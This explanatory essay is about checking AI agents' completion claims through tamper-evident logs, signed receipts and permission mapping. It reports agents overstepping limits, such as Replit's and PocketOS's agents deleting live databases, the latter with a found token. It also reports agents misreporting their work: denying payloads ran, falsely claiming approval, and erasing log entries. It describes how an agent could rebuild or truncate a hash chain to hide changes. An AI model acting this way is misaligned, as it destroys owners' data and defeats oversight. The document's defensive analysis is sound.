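Researchers have found the clearest problems among services that resell access to AI models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared what ten such services charged for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the cost implied by their published prices and reported token counts. The charges matched for eight services. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%, with the larger overcharge coming from a service that billed $11.09 instead of $6.81.

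Passing this test shows only that a service did its arithmetic correctly. OpenAI's own service reported 201,060 output tokens for a set of prompts, and one of the eight services reported 365,097 for the same set. That service's charge matched its prices exactly, but the match couldn't establish whether the model had really written that many tokens.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a non-random sample of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Six let customers check their remaining balance, and at all six the money deducted matched the reported usage to the cent. But when the researchers sent the same question to OpenAI and the resellers, OpenAI reported 36 input tokens and three resellers reported about 4,417.

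The resellers may have added long hidden instructions to each request, in which case the extra tokens were real, or they may have reported tokens that never existed. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which. Of the five resellers that reported more than 4,000 extra tokens, only one let the researchers check the balance, and it charged for the extra tokens.

An inflated meter can let a false claim pass. If the agent that claimed to have read 500 documents read only 160, at 2,000 input tokens each, an accurate meter shows 320,000 tokens, far below the 1,000,000 that 500 documents would need. But if a reseller adds 4,380 tokens to each of the 160 requests, the meter shows about 1,020,000, and the claim passes. The owner can detect the inflation by sending the same short request to the reseller and to the original provider and comparing the counts.

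Checking the original provider is harder because it may charge for reasoning the customer never sees. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three methods for auditing token counts and found that a dishonest provider could overcharge undetected under all of them. The paper attributes this to the methods' reliance on evidence from the provider, and recommends alternatives such as having a third party run the request again.

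Even if the count is correct, a provider could overcharge by covertly making its model write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, and 7 of 15 services tested positive. They couldn't see inside the services, so they don't regard the results as proof that any provider lengthened answers deliberately.

These studies show that a reseller or model provider can overcharge, and that some resellers have charged more than their own figures justify. They give much less reason to doubt a bill for machine time, since the owner can check whether a machine is running and compare its hours with the bill. A supplier that pads its bills also isn't trying to protect the agent, but the padding usually makes the agent's work look larger than it was, so it matters most when the owner treats a large bill as a sign of work done.

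### Linking a charge to the task

An accurate payment record may not show why the payment happened. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are correct, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

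Luitel proposes a task reference, a unique code that is attached to every request and appears in each company's records. The code alone doesn't show that the customer allowed the purchase, so the agent's provider would also sign a record of what the customer had approved. The retailer would check that record before completing the sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers part of this by recording the limits the customer approved. It doesn't determine who bears the loss in a dispute or how long companies must keep the records.

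More simply, the shop can give every refund for the double charges the same code, because Stripe lets merchants attach their own data to each refund and include it as a column in the balance report. The owner can then separate these refunds from the shop's ordinary ones, including any that a colleague issues on the same day.

An agent that adds the code itself could leave it off a mistaken refund or put it on an unrelated one. It is safer to route the agent's requests through a small program that the agent can't edit, which adds the code and holds the only key the agent can use. The owner should still look at the refunds without the code. If the ledger contains 1,200 refunds with the code and 15 without it from the same afternoon, and no colleague recognises the 15, the agent may have found another way to send money.

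## Logs and receipts that reveal alteration

The small program that holds the shop's refund key can log each request it sends, including details that the processor's ledger can't provide, such as which instruction led to a refund and whether a person approved it. But the owner may not read the log until weeks later, and needs to know that nobody has changed it in the meantime.

Logs built from hashes reveal tampering, provided someone keeps a short piece of data out of reach of anyone who might alter the logs.

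### From one hash to an outside witness

The simplest protection is a hash of each entry, like the hashes Git computes for files. If the owner has the hash of "refund 417, $40" and someone later changes the amount to $400, the new text won't match the hash. But the owner would have to keep 1,200 hashes for 1,200 refunds.

A hash chain reduces this to one. The hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

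*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. As with Git commits, changing entry 417 changes every hash from there to entry 1,200. An owner who has kept only the last hash can recompute the chain and detect a changed, missing or reordered entry anywhere in the log.

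Showing an accountant that one refund is in the chain means handing over every later entry too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes all 1,200 entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 600. Repeating this gives 300, 150, 75, 38, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1, called the root. (When the number is odd, the last hash pairs with a copy of itself.)

Getting from 1,200 hashes to one takes 11 rounds, so the proof for refund 417 has 11 hashes, one for each round. The accountant hashes the refund entry, joins the result with the first of the 11 and hashes again, then repeats this with the other ten. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 352 bytes and reveals nothing readable about the other 1,199 refunds. Doubling the log adds one hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a calculation by the computer scientists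 Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

The program can then sign the root with a private key, so someone who edits the log without the key can't produce a valid signature for the new version. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) warns in *NovaFabric*, which describes a system for recording agents' runs, that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a signature also doesn't show that a person intended a particular refund.

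Finally, the program sends the signed root to an outside witness, such as the accountant or a time-stamping service. The witness needs to keep only the root and the date, and never sees the log. The key holder can still sign a second version of the log, but its root won't match the one the witness kept.

| Step | What it adds | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of an entry | Reveals a change to that entry | Replace the entry and its hash together |
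| Hash chain | One hash covers every entry and their order | Rebuild the chain, or cut off its end |
| Merkle tree | A short proof for a single entry | Rebuild the tree |
| Signature | Rebuilding now requires the key | Sign a false version with the key |
| Outside deposit | A rebuilt log no longer matches the witness's copy | Change entries made since the last deposit, or record false ones |

### From time stamps to web certificates

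Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who published a method for time-stamping documents in 1991. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey addressed the harder case of a log on a computer that an intruder might take over. Their method protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon gets the current key but can't use it to recover the morning's keys, so any change to the morning's entries is detectable. The intruder can still write false entries from noon onwards, and no later design has prevented this.

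In 2009, Crosby and Wallach published a tree structure that supports two kinds of short proof. One shows that an entry is in the log, and the other shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. The second lets a reader check for changes to old entries without downloading the whole log again.

Certificate Transparency applied this method to the whole web. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, so a certificate issued to an impostor can make a browser accept a fake site. When every certificate is in a public log, a website's owner can look for any they didn't request.

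The operator of a public log could still keep two versions and show them to different readers. Each version would pass every check on its own. To prevent this, some logs have independent witnesses countersign each root before readers accept it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to a 2016 protocol called CoSi. The shop's owner and accountant could do something similar by comparing the roots they have received.

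### Rebuilding 900 entries in 0.04 seconds

Suppose an agent with administrator rights deletes entry 300 from a hash-chained log to hide a mistaken refund. It then has to recompute the hashes of the 900 entries that followed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that writing and chaining one entry took about 48 microseconds, so the agent would need about 0.04 seconds. The new chain would be valid, and so would the new signature if the signing key is on the same computer.

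*Bounded Loops* (2026) says its log's hash chain protects only against partial edits, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can rewrite the whole chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI-assisted genetic design, points out that removing the latest entries is even easier. Nothing needs rebuilding, because the first 1,100 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. The witness should therefore keep the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

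Now suppose the refund program had sent the latest hash to the accountant at noon, after entry 800. If the agent deletes entry 300 at 3 p.m., the rebuilt chain won't match the accountant's hash, and the owner will know that something in the first 800 entries has changed. The agent can still rewrite entries 801 to 1,200 without detection until the program sends another hash. If the program sends one after every 100 entries, the agent can rewrite at most the latest 100 without detection.

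An agent that can delay the deposits can keep this window open. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having someone outside watch for deposits that don't arrive. The accountant could do this by expecting an email every hour, even if the hash hasn't changed.

A team can also test its own log by tampering with it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) recommends removing, altering and reordering entries, cutting off the end of the log, and rebuilding the entire chain. The verifier should catch all of these changes, although it can catch a full rebuild only when outside deposits are turned on.

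### What Agent Flight Recorder detected, and what it cost

For each action, Agent Flight Recorder stores what the agent proposed, which policies applied, whether a person approved it, what ran, what changed, what information the agent used, which software versions were involved and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers.

After every 100 events, the system builds a Merkle tree and links its root to the previous batch:

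*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and *R*ₜ is the 32-byte value that the system publishes on a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value won't match what comes before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with simulated logs of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and recorded how often each version of the system caught the change:

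| Change | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain on its own missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. These results confirm that each layer works as the theory predicts, but they don't measure how well the system would resist a resourceful attacker, because the researchers chose the attacks themselves.

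Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. Publishing the deposits for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The shop's 1,200 refunds would need 12 deposits, costing about $83 in total on Ethereum or 3 cents on the cheaper network. The dollar figures are projections because Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

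Some of the practical benefit required no cryptography. In a simulated incident, searching the plain log for the one safety check that mattered returned 79 matches. Storing policy checks in their own field made it possible to find the right one directly.

Brömme proposes a similar design, a blockchain-anchored "black box", but gives no measurements of it. It would publish the hashes of high-impact events, such as approvals and outside tool calls, immediately and those of routine messages in batches. It also requires a fixed format for every event, because two programs could otherwise write the same refund with its fields in a different order, get different hashes and raise a false alarm.

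Brömme also warns that the time of a deposit isn't the time of the event. Network delays and fees can affect the order in which deposits reach the blockchain, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

### Does the shop need a blockchain?

Agent Flight Recorder caught the duplicate logs by comparing them with a 32-byte value that the log's keeper couldn't change. Recording that value in an accountant's notebook would have worked as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test any alternative to a blockchain, and they agree that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. They think the case for a blockchain is strongest when a dispute is between organisations that never agreed on a witness both would trust.

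| Method | Whom the reader has to trust | Does it preserve the entries themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage provider | Yes, until the lock expires |
| Signed cloud audit log | The cloud provider | Only if someone also protects the log files |
| Time-stamping service | The service | No, only a hash |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or its witnesses | Usually only hashes or encrypted records |
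| Public blockchain | No single company, but the network must stay available | No, only a hash |

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted before a set date, so the original survives an attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' permissions, suggests using such storage for the latest hash in the system's chain. The shop could store the whole log there, since 1,200 entries of 512 bytes take up only about 0.6 MB.

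Permanent storage can conflict with a customer's request to delete personal data. aiAuthZ addresses this by encrypting the sensitive details, storing them outside the chain and including only their hashes in it. The operator can then erase the details without invalidating the chain.

AWS CloudTrail is a cloud audit log that records requests to a customer's account. AWS signs digests of the log files. For the 12 machines, the log could show which account was used to request each stop and when. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, it doesn't cover an agent's prompts and replies. It would also omit the refunds, which go through the payment processor. The customer has to trust AWS, which is reasonable for a shop if any dispute would be with its own agent.

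A blockchain therefore offers the shop almost nothing beyond what an accountant's inbox or a write-once store that the agent can't reach already provides. It would be more useful if the shop had to convince another company that distrusted both the shop and its accountant.

### Receipts from the agent's side and from the service

A signed receipt is a statement about a single request, with a signature that anyone can check using the signer's public key. If the software running the agent signs "refund 417 succeeded", the receipt is just the agent's report with a signature attached. An agent can't forge the payment processor's signature on that receipt without the processor's private key.

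If the processor signs each receipt, the agent can safely deliver it to the owner, because any change would invalidate the signature. The agent could still withhold receipts. If it hands over 1,200, the owner can confirm those 1,200 refunds but can't rule out others.

Figuera designed a system called Sello in which the agent doesn't handle the receipts:

1. The service checks the agent's authorisation and carries out or refuses the request.
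2. It writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the result.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs it.
4. It publishes the receipt in a public log, where the owner can find it later.

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting network delays. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera also surveyed seven similar systems and scored all of them as lacking signatures by the receiving service, with most of them signing on the side of the agent or its operator. (The score for one, Signet, seems too harsh, since Figuera describes its servers as signing replies with their own keys.)

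No service had adopted Sello when Figuera published the design in May 2026, and services have little reason to unless customers or regulators ask. An agent that uses only services outside the scheme leaves no receipts. Even with wide adoption, the owner might not get every receipt, because a log could return only ten out of 20 and those ten would still pass every check. To rule this out, the owner would have to download the whole log, query several independent logs, or use one that signs a statement that its answer is complete.

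The shop can get most of the benefit by logging in to the processor and reading its ledger. Signed receipts would be more useful with a service that gives customers no history to look up, or one that might later change its own records.

### A valid log with a missing email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm whose agent sends emails and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway, which all such emails must go through, recorded four from the agent's account.

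The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the entry may have been lost from the log, or a person may have used the same account. Checking the log more carefully can't show which of these happened, and without the gateway's record nobody would know that the log was missing an email.

Zhao proves that this limit is general. Applied to the shop, the argument compares two possible histories. In one, the agent issued 1,200 refunds and logged them all. In the other, it also issued one to an accomplice and didn't log it. The log is identical in both, and so are its hashes, its signature and any copy of the root that the accountant holds. No check based on these alone can tell the two histories apart. The owner needs a record of refunds that the agent's side didn't write, such as the processor's ledger. (An intact record may still fail to cover the claim, as with the web pages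 cut off at eight megabytes.)

A log can also preserve false entries perfectly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and writes the transcript. They added a hash chain to the harness's records, then made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate program also logged the traffic to the model and the processes that ran, and its record exposed all 28 falsehoods.

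In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, checking against the second record revealed 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 untouched records, it raised no false alarms about invented or changed entries, but it found real gaps in 15. The harness SWE-agent rejects some replies, for instance when the model calls several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs had such gaps, although nobody had tampered with them and each appeared complete.

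Dai and colleagues also found that a model provider's records can serve as outside evidence. They retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own record exactly. Where a provider keeps such copies, the shop could check a suspicious transcript against them without having prepared anything in advance.

A record of messages can't reveal that a result was falsified before it reached the model. When Dai and colleagues changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the transcript, the record of messages contained the same false results. A separate record of processes showed the failures in all 11 runs in which tests had failed. A recorder is therefore most useful where an action takes effect.

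Even a complete and accurate log records only past events, so the owner still has to ask the cloud provider whether a machine is running now.

### The payload that ran 19 times

Checking only the present state has the opposite weakness, because an agent can remove traces of earlier events. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted a file in the folders of agents that had an ordinary data-processing task. The file had the same name as a standard Python module, so Python could load it by mistake. When loaded, it ran a harmless "payload" that left a marker on the disk, and then worked like the real module. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change.

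The payload ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. In 46 of these 62, the agent wrote something that showed awareness of a risk. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the problem, so in at least 33 trials the agent noticed a risk but left it out of its final report.

Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem denied that the payload had run, but the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. The denials may have been mistakes, but someone who relied on those reports would have had no reason to look for damage.

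The marker was not reliable evidence either. Agents deleted it in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four, perhaps to tidy up. In another trial, the payload never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The monitor's history showed which case was which because it contained each change as well as the final result.

The rates may not carry over to other settings, because each model had only six trials and every trial used the same simple harness on a machine without network access. GPT-6 Astra avoided the payload in all six of its trials by running Python from a different folder.

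### What official guidance asks for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for certain sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Surapani and colleagues add that providers must keep the logs. The Act doesn't prescribe hash chains or outside witnesses. An agent that issues refunds for a shop probably isn't high-risk. International and European standards for AI logging were nearly complete in September 2026.

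US guidance addresses the shop's problem more directly. Surapani and colleagues report that a cybersecurity centre at NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

The IETF, an internet standards body, has a draft on agents' identities that requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A record that met this minimum could show that the agent requested a refund but not which customer it was for.

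## How broad permissions can undermine the evidence

An accountant's mailbox or a write-once store protects a log only if the agent can't reach it. The shop's owner therefore needs to know what the agent's administrator rights let it reach, including records unrelated to its task.

### Why operations agents get so much access

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions the job requires. Organisations rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found excess permissions in 99.8% of them. Excess permissions tend to persist because their holders rarely use them.

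An agent is harder to restrict than an ordinary program because it receives requests in everyday language, chooses its tools along the way and may work across several systems. Someone who asks an agent to find out why the shop's checkout is slow can't say in advance whether it will need to read a log, restart a server or change a database. The easy solution is to give the agent the same rights as the person who runs it. In the Financial Times story *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions.

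In December 2025, a disruption at AWS affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they are spending. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The accounts differ on the agent's part in the disruption, but in both the agent had excess permissions.

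Agents may also use rights they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks where a tool with limited rights was enough. Six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. The problem became much worse after a tool failed. Small open-weight models had some of the highest rates, so the best current agents may be more restrained.

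Broad rights also extend beyond the agent's workspace, the folders and machines where it does its job. Suppose the shop's monitoring server runs on its own machine in the same cloud account as the 12 unused machines. The agent has no reason to log in to the server, so it is outside the workspace. But it is still in the agent's trust domain, because the rights that let the agent stop the 12 machines also let it stop the server.

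### Six ways a record can stop being good evidence

An agent with broad enough permissions can make a record unreliable without editing it. Each change in the table removes a different property that the owner relies on, and ordinary work can also remove these properties.

| Change | Property lost | Ordinary work that can cause it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the record | Integrity: the entries are as the recorder wrote them | Correcting or reformatting old entries | A copy, or its hash, where the agent has no access |
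| Changing what feeds the record | Fidelity: the entries reflect what happened | Silencing a noisy warning | Entries from the system where the action takes effect |
| Changing who may write to it | Attribution: only the expected writers made entries | Giving a colleague temporary access and forgetting to end it | A second person's approval for changes to permissions |
| Removing the record | Availability: the owner can still read it | Deleting old logs to free disk space | An off-site copy that nobody can delete before a set date |
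| Producing the entry without the work | Relevance: the entry appears only if the work happened | Running a test script against the live system | A check on the consequences, such as a bank statement |
| Changing the acceptance condition | A fixed standard | Updating an outdated test | A copy of the condition from before the run |

A change to the list of writers is easy to miss because someone can reverse it afterwards, as with branch protection. A change to the acceptance condition can undermine the check even when every record is intact. For example, if "each extra charge has one successful refund" becomes "each extra charge has a refund request", the processor's ledger is still accurate, but the owner compares it with the wrong standard.

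Some of these changes are hard to excuse. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases in which agents merged changes into the main code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Other changes come from trying to help or tidy up, which may be why agents in the module-shadowing study deleted the marker file.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher complained that an agent called Ash had published the names of lab members. Ash responded by removing names, email addresses and descriptions of people's research from its memory file and daily logs. The logs were meant to be append-only, but Ash could modify them like any other file in its workspace. Although the complaint was about privacy, the deletions left a gap in the record of whom Ash had dealt with.

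### The deleted secret that was still in the mailbox

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents had their own servers and email accounts, unrestricted shell access and, in some cases, administrator rights on their machines.

In one test, a researcher who was not Ash's owner told it a fictional password and asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it wiped the email setup on its own machine instead and reported that the password was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the email still there.

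The owner's check worked because it used the provider's copy, which survived because Ash's tools were limited. Ash had its own account with the provider, so an agent with better tools could probably have deleted that copy as well.

Another agent, Jarvis, shared storage with its email server, so it could edit the stored messages. A researcher repeatedly urged it to "correct" a bank account number in them, and it refused each time. The refusals are a good sign about Jarvis, but the integrity of the emails still depended on its judgement.

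The study warns against reading too much into such refusals. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, after which the agent deleted its memory and configuration files and accepted a new administrator. Anyone who can persuade an agent can therefore also reach the records it can change. The researchers set out to show that such failures exist, so their results are little guide to how common the failures are.

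### A database that was not beyond recovery

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Lemkin described the app as a demo, although the data was real.

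The cause was also largely undisputed. The development and live versions shared one database, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised. An agent allowed to experiment on test data was therefore also allowed to experiment on live data.

Other parts of the story come from Lemkin alone. He says he told the agent 11 times in capital letters not to make changes, and that it covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces his posts from the time, which support this account but are still one customer's description.

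The claim that the agent "panicked" has even weaker support because it comes from the agent's explanation. In the same exchanges, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring it was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Most false reports in this area overstate success, but this one overstated the damage, and Lemkin could have lost the data by believing it.

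### When the backups went with the data

Two incidents in 2026 show the risk of granting the same permissions over data and its backups. A backup is also evidence, since it may be the only record of what a database contained before an agent changed it.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to AWS on 26 February. The tool he used, Terraform, keeps a "state file" that lists the machines and databases it manages. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and started creating duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only those duplicates.

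While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, his online course platform. It then proposed having Terraform delete everything in the state file, since Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and all the automated backups he could see.

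The agent had replaced the state file, the list that defined the clean-up job, though there is no evidence that it did so intentionally. The clean-up was successful according to the new list, so an owner who checked only whether everything on it was gone would have confirmed the agent's work.

AWS support found a copy of the database that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent, which had advised him to keep the two projects separate. He had combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

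The second incident, on 24 April, affected PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything.

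Railway's version, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on how the deletion happened but not on two important points:

| | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Token** | Every Railway token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
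| **Backups** | Gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume | Customers' backups appeared unavailable, but Railway also had off-site copies |
| **Data** | About three months of records missing | All recovered |

Crane wrote before the recovery, so his account of the missing data may have been accurate at the time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, also reports the loss of all backups and does not mention Railway's off-site copies.

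In both incidents, the provider recovered the data from a copy that the customer's credentials couldn't delete. Customers can't count on this, though. When another Railway customer accidentally deleted data inside a database and asked for the same help, Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", according to *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume.

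While PocketOS waited, its customers rebuilt their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories. The token couldn't reach any of these records, but each covered only part of what the database had held. They also revealed that some recent customers were still paying through Stripe but had no account in the restored database.

### Listing everyone who could change a source

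PocketOS had never given its agent the right to delete live data. The agent obtained that right by finding a token. A list of the permissions an owner has granted is therefore not enough to show which records are independent. The owner can use this procedure instead:

1. For each source, list everyone who can add, change or remove entries, or change what feeds it. Include programs and agents as well as people.
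2. Add everyone who can grant those rights, take over an account on the list, or get someone on the list to act for them. Anyone who can read a stored password or token can take over its account.
3. Repeat step 2 for each new name until the list stops growing.
4. Reject the source if the agent is on the list.

If *L*₀ is the first list, each round gives

*L*ₙ₊₁ = *L*ₙ + everyone who can obtain the rights of someone in *L*ₙ

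and the owner stops when a round adds nobody. Including people who can grant rights matters because rights can change during a run. Without them, the owner would miss an agent that can't edit a log in the morning but can give itself permission in the afternoon.

The procedure works backwards through a map of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, which Surapani and colleagues call a "delegation graph". They also discuss the "confused deputy", a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. If the shop's build service can change the live system and the agent can instruct the build service, the agent belongs on the list too.

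Reviewers may have to assess the permissions of several agents together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company can combine. For example, if one agent can edit a logging program's settings and another can restart the program, together they could change what the log records.

Here is the result for the shop, assuming that its email server runs in the main cloud account:

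| Source | First list | Later additions | Is the agent on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch protection rules | Repository administrators | None needed | Yes, from the start |
| Cloud log with a 90-day retention period | The cloud provider; administrators, who can shorten the period | None needed | Yes, from the start |
| Monitoring server | The monitoring program and its operator | Cloud administrators, who control the machine it runs on | Yes, after one round |
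| Log copy in a second cloud account | The owner | Whoever runs the email server that receives the owner's password resets; then the cloud administrators | Yes, after two rounds |
| Payment processor's ledger | The processor | The processor's staff | No |
| Shop's bank statement | The bank | The bank's staff | No |

The agent could get into the second cloud account even though it has no login for it, because the owner can reset the password by email and the agent administers the machine that receives the email. Sending the resets to a mailbox outside the shop's systems would prevent this. In a small business, access to many accounts probably depends on the owner's email.

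The processor's ledger counts as evidence the agent cannot alter, even though the agent administers the shop's account with the processor. The agent can add entries by issuing refunds, but the shop has no right to edit or delete old entries, so it can't give the agent that right. The agent might lock the owner out of the account, but the owner could still get the records from the processor.

The owner should look up the permissions directly with each provider instead of asking the agent for a list. Two agents in *Agents of Chaos* made a similar mistake. When someone warned them that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, they messaged that account to ask. The account replied that it was still their owner, and both agents accepted this as proof, even though an impostor would have said the same.

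A rejected source can still catch honest errors, but the owner shouldn't treat it as decisive when they suspect a cover-up or when an accident could have changed the record along with the work.

### What the safeguards cost

Separation of duties means that whoever does the work doesn't also approve it or control its record. For the shop's three jobs, this restricts the agent only slightly. It can write the fix but not merge it. It can request refunds through a program that accepts only the 1,200 listed charges, once each. It can stop the 12 named machines but not delete them. The main drawbacks are an hour or two of setup and the need to know the task in advance.

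Separate accounts for test and live systems also take little effort to set up compared with the damage they prevent. According to Replit's documentation, Replit now gives each app separate databases for development and live use, and its agent can't modify the live one. The customer has to approve any change that a new version of the app would make to the live database's structure. These limits make the agent less useful, since it can't correct a wrong price in the live data even if the customer asks it to.

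A read-only login for the checker is easy to set up, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. If the login reads from a copy, as Replit's agent does for live data, very recent changes can take a moment to appear. A checker that looks for a refund too soon may report it as missing.

Retention locks and delayed deletion give people time to notice a mistake. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. Replit keeps removed databases for seven days. A 48-hour delay can run out over a weekend: the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so somebody would have had to notice it by Sunday afternoon. Delays also affect completion claims, since an agent that reports a customer's data as deleted is wrong until the delay ends, because the data still exists.

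Grigorev added deletion protection but points out that a command can switch it off, so it works better against accidents than against an agent set on deleting something. He also started testing his backups every night. A program restores the latest one to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. This test would have revealed a missing backup within a day.

Second approval takes the most time. If a person spends 30 seconds on each of the 1,200 refunds, the job takes ten hours, and the approver will probably stop reading long before the end. It makes more sense to approve the list of charges once and review individually only the refunds that aren't on it. Amazon has made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is reasonable where one change can affect many customers.

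Approval also helps only if the approver sees what will change. Grigorev read the agent's proposal before the deletion and let it continue because the reasoning made sense. A list of the systems to be deleted would have included the course database. He now reviews each plan himself and runs the commands by hand, which is safe but gives up much of the benefit of having an agent.

Written instructions are the easiest safeguard to add and the least reliable. Lemkin reports that his warnings failed, and PocketOS reports the same of its rules against destructive commands. Crane concludes that the systems the agent uses must enforce the limits, and Grigorev reached a similar view. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, lists as a theme that access boundaries matter more than blocking every dangerous command. The results of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* support this.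 If agents turn to more powerful tools after a failure, as the PocketOS agent did, the owner needs to remove the spare tokens as well as tell the agent not to use them.

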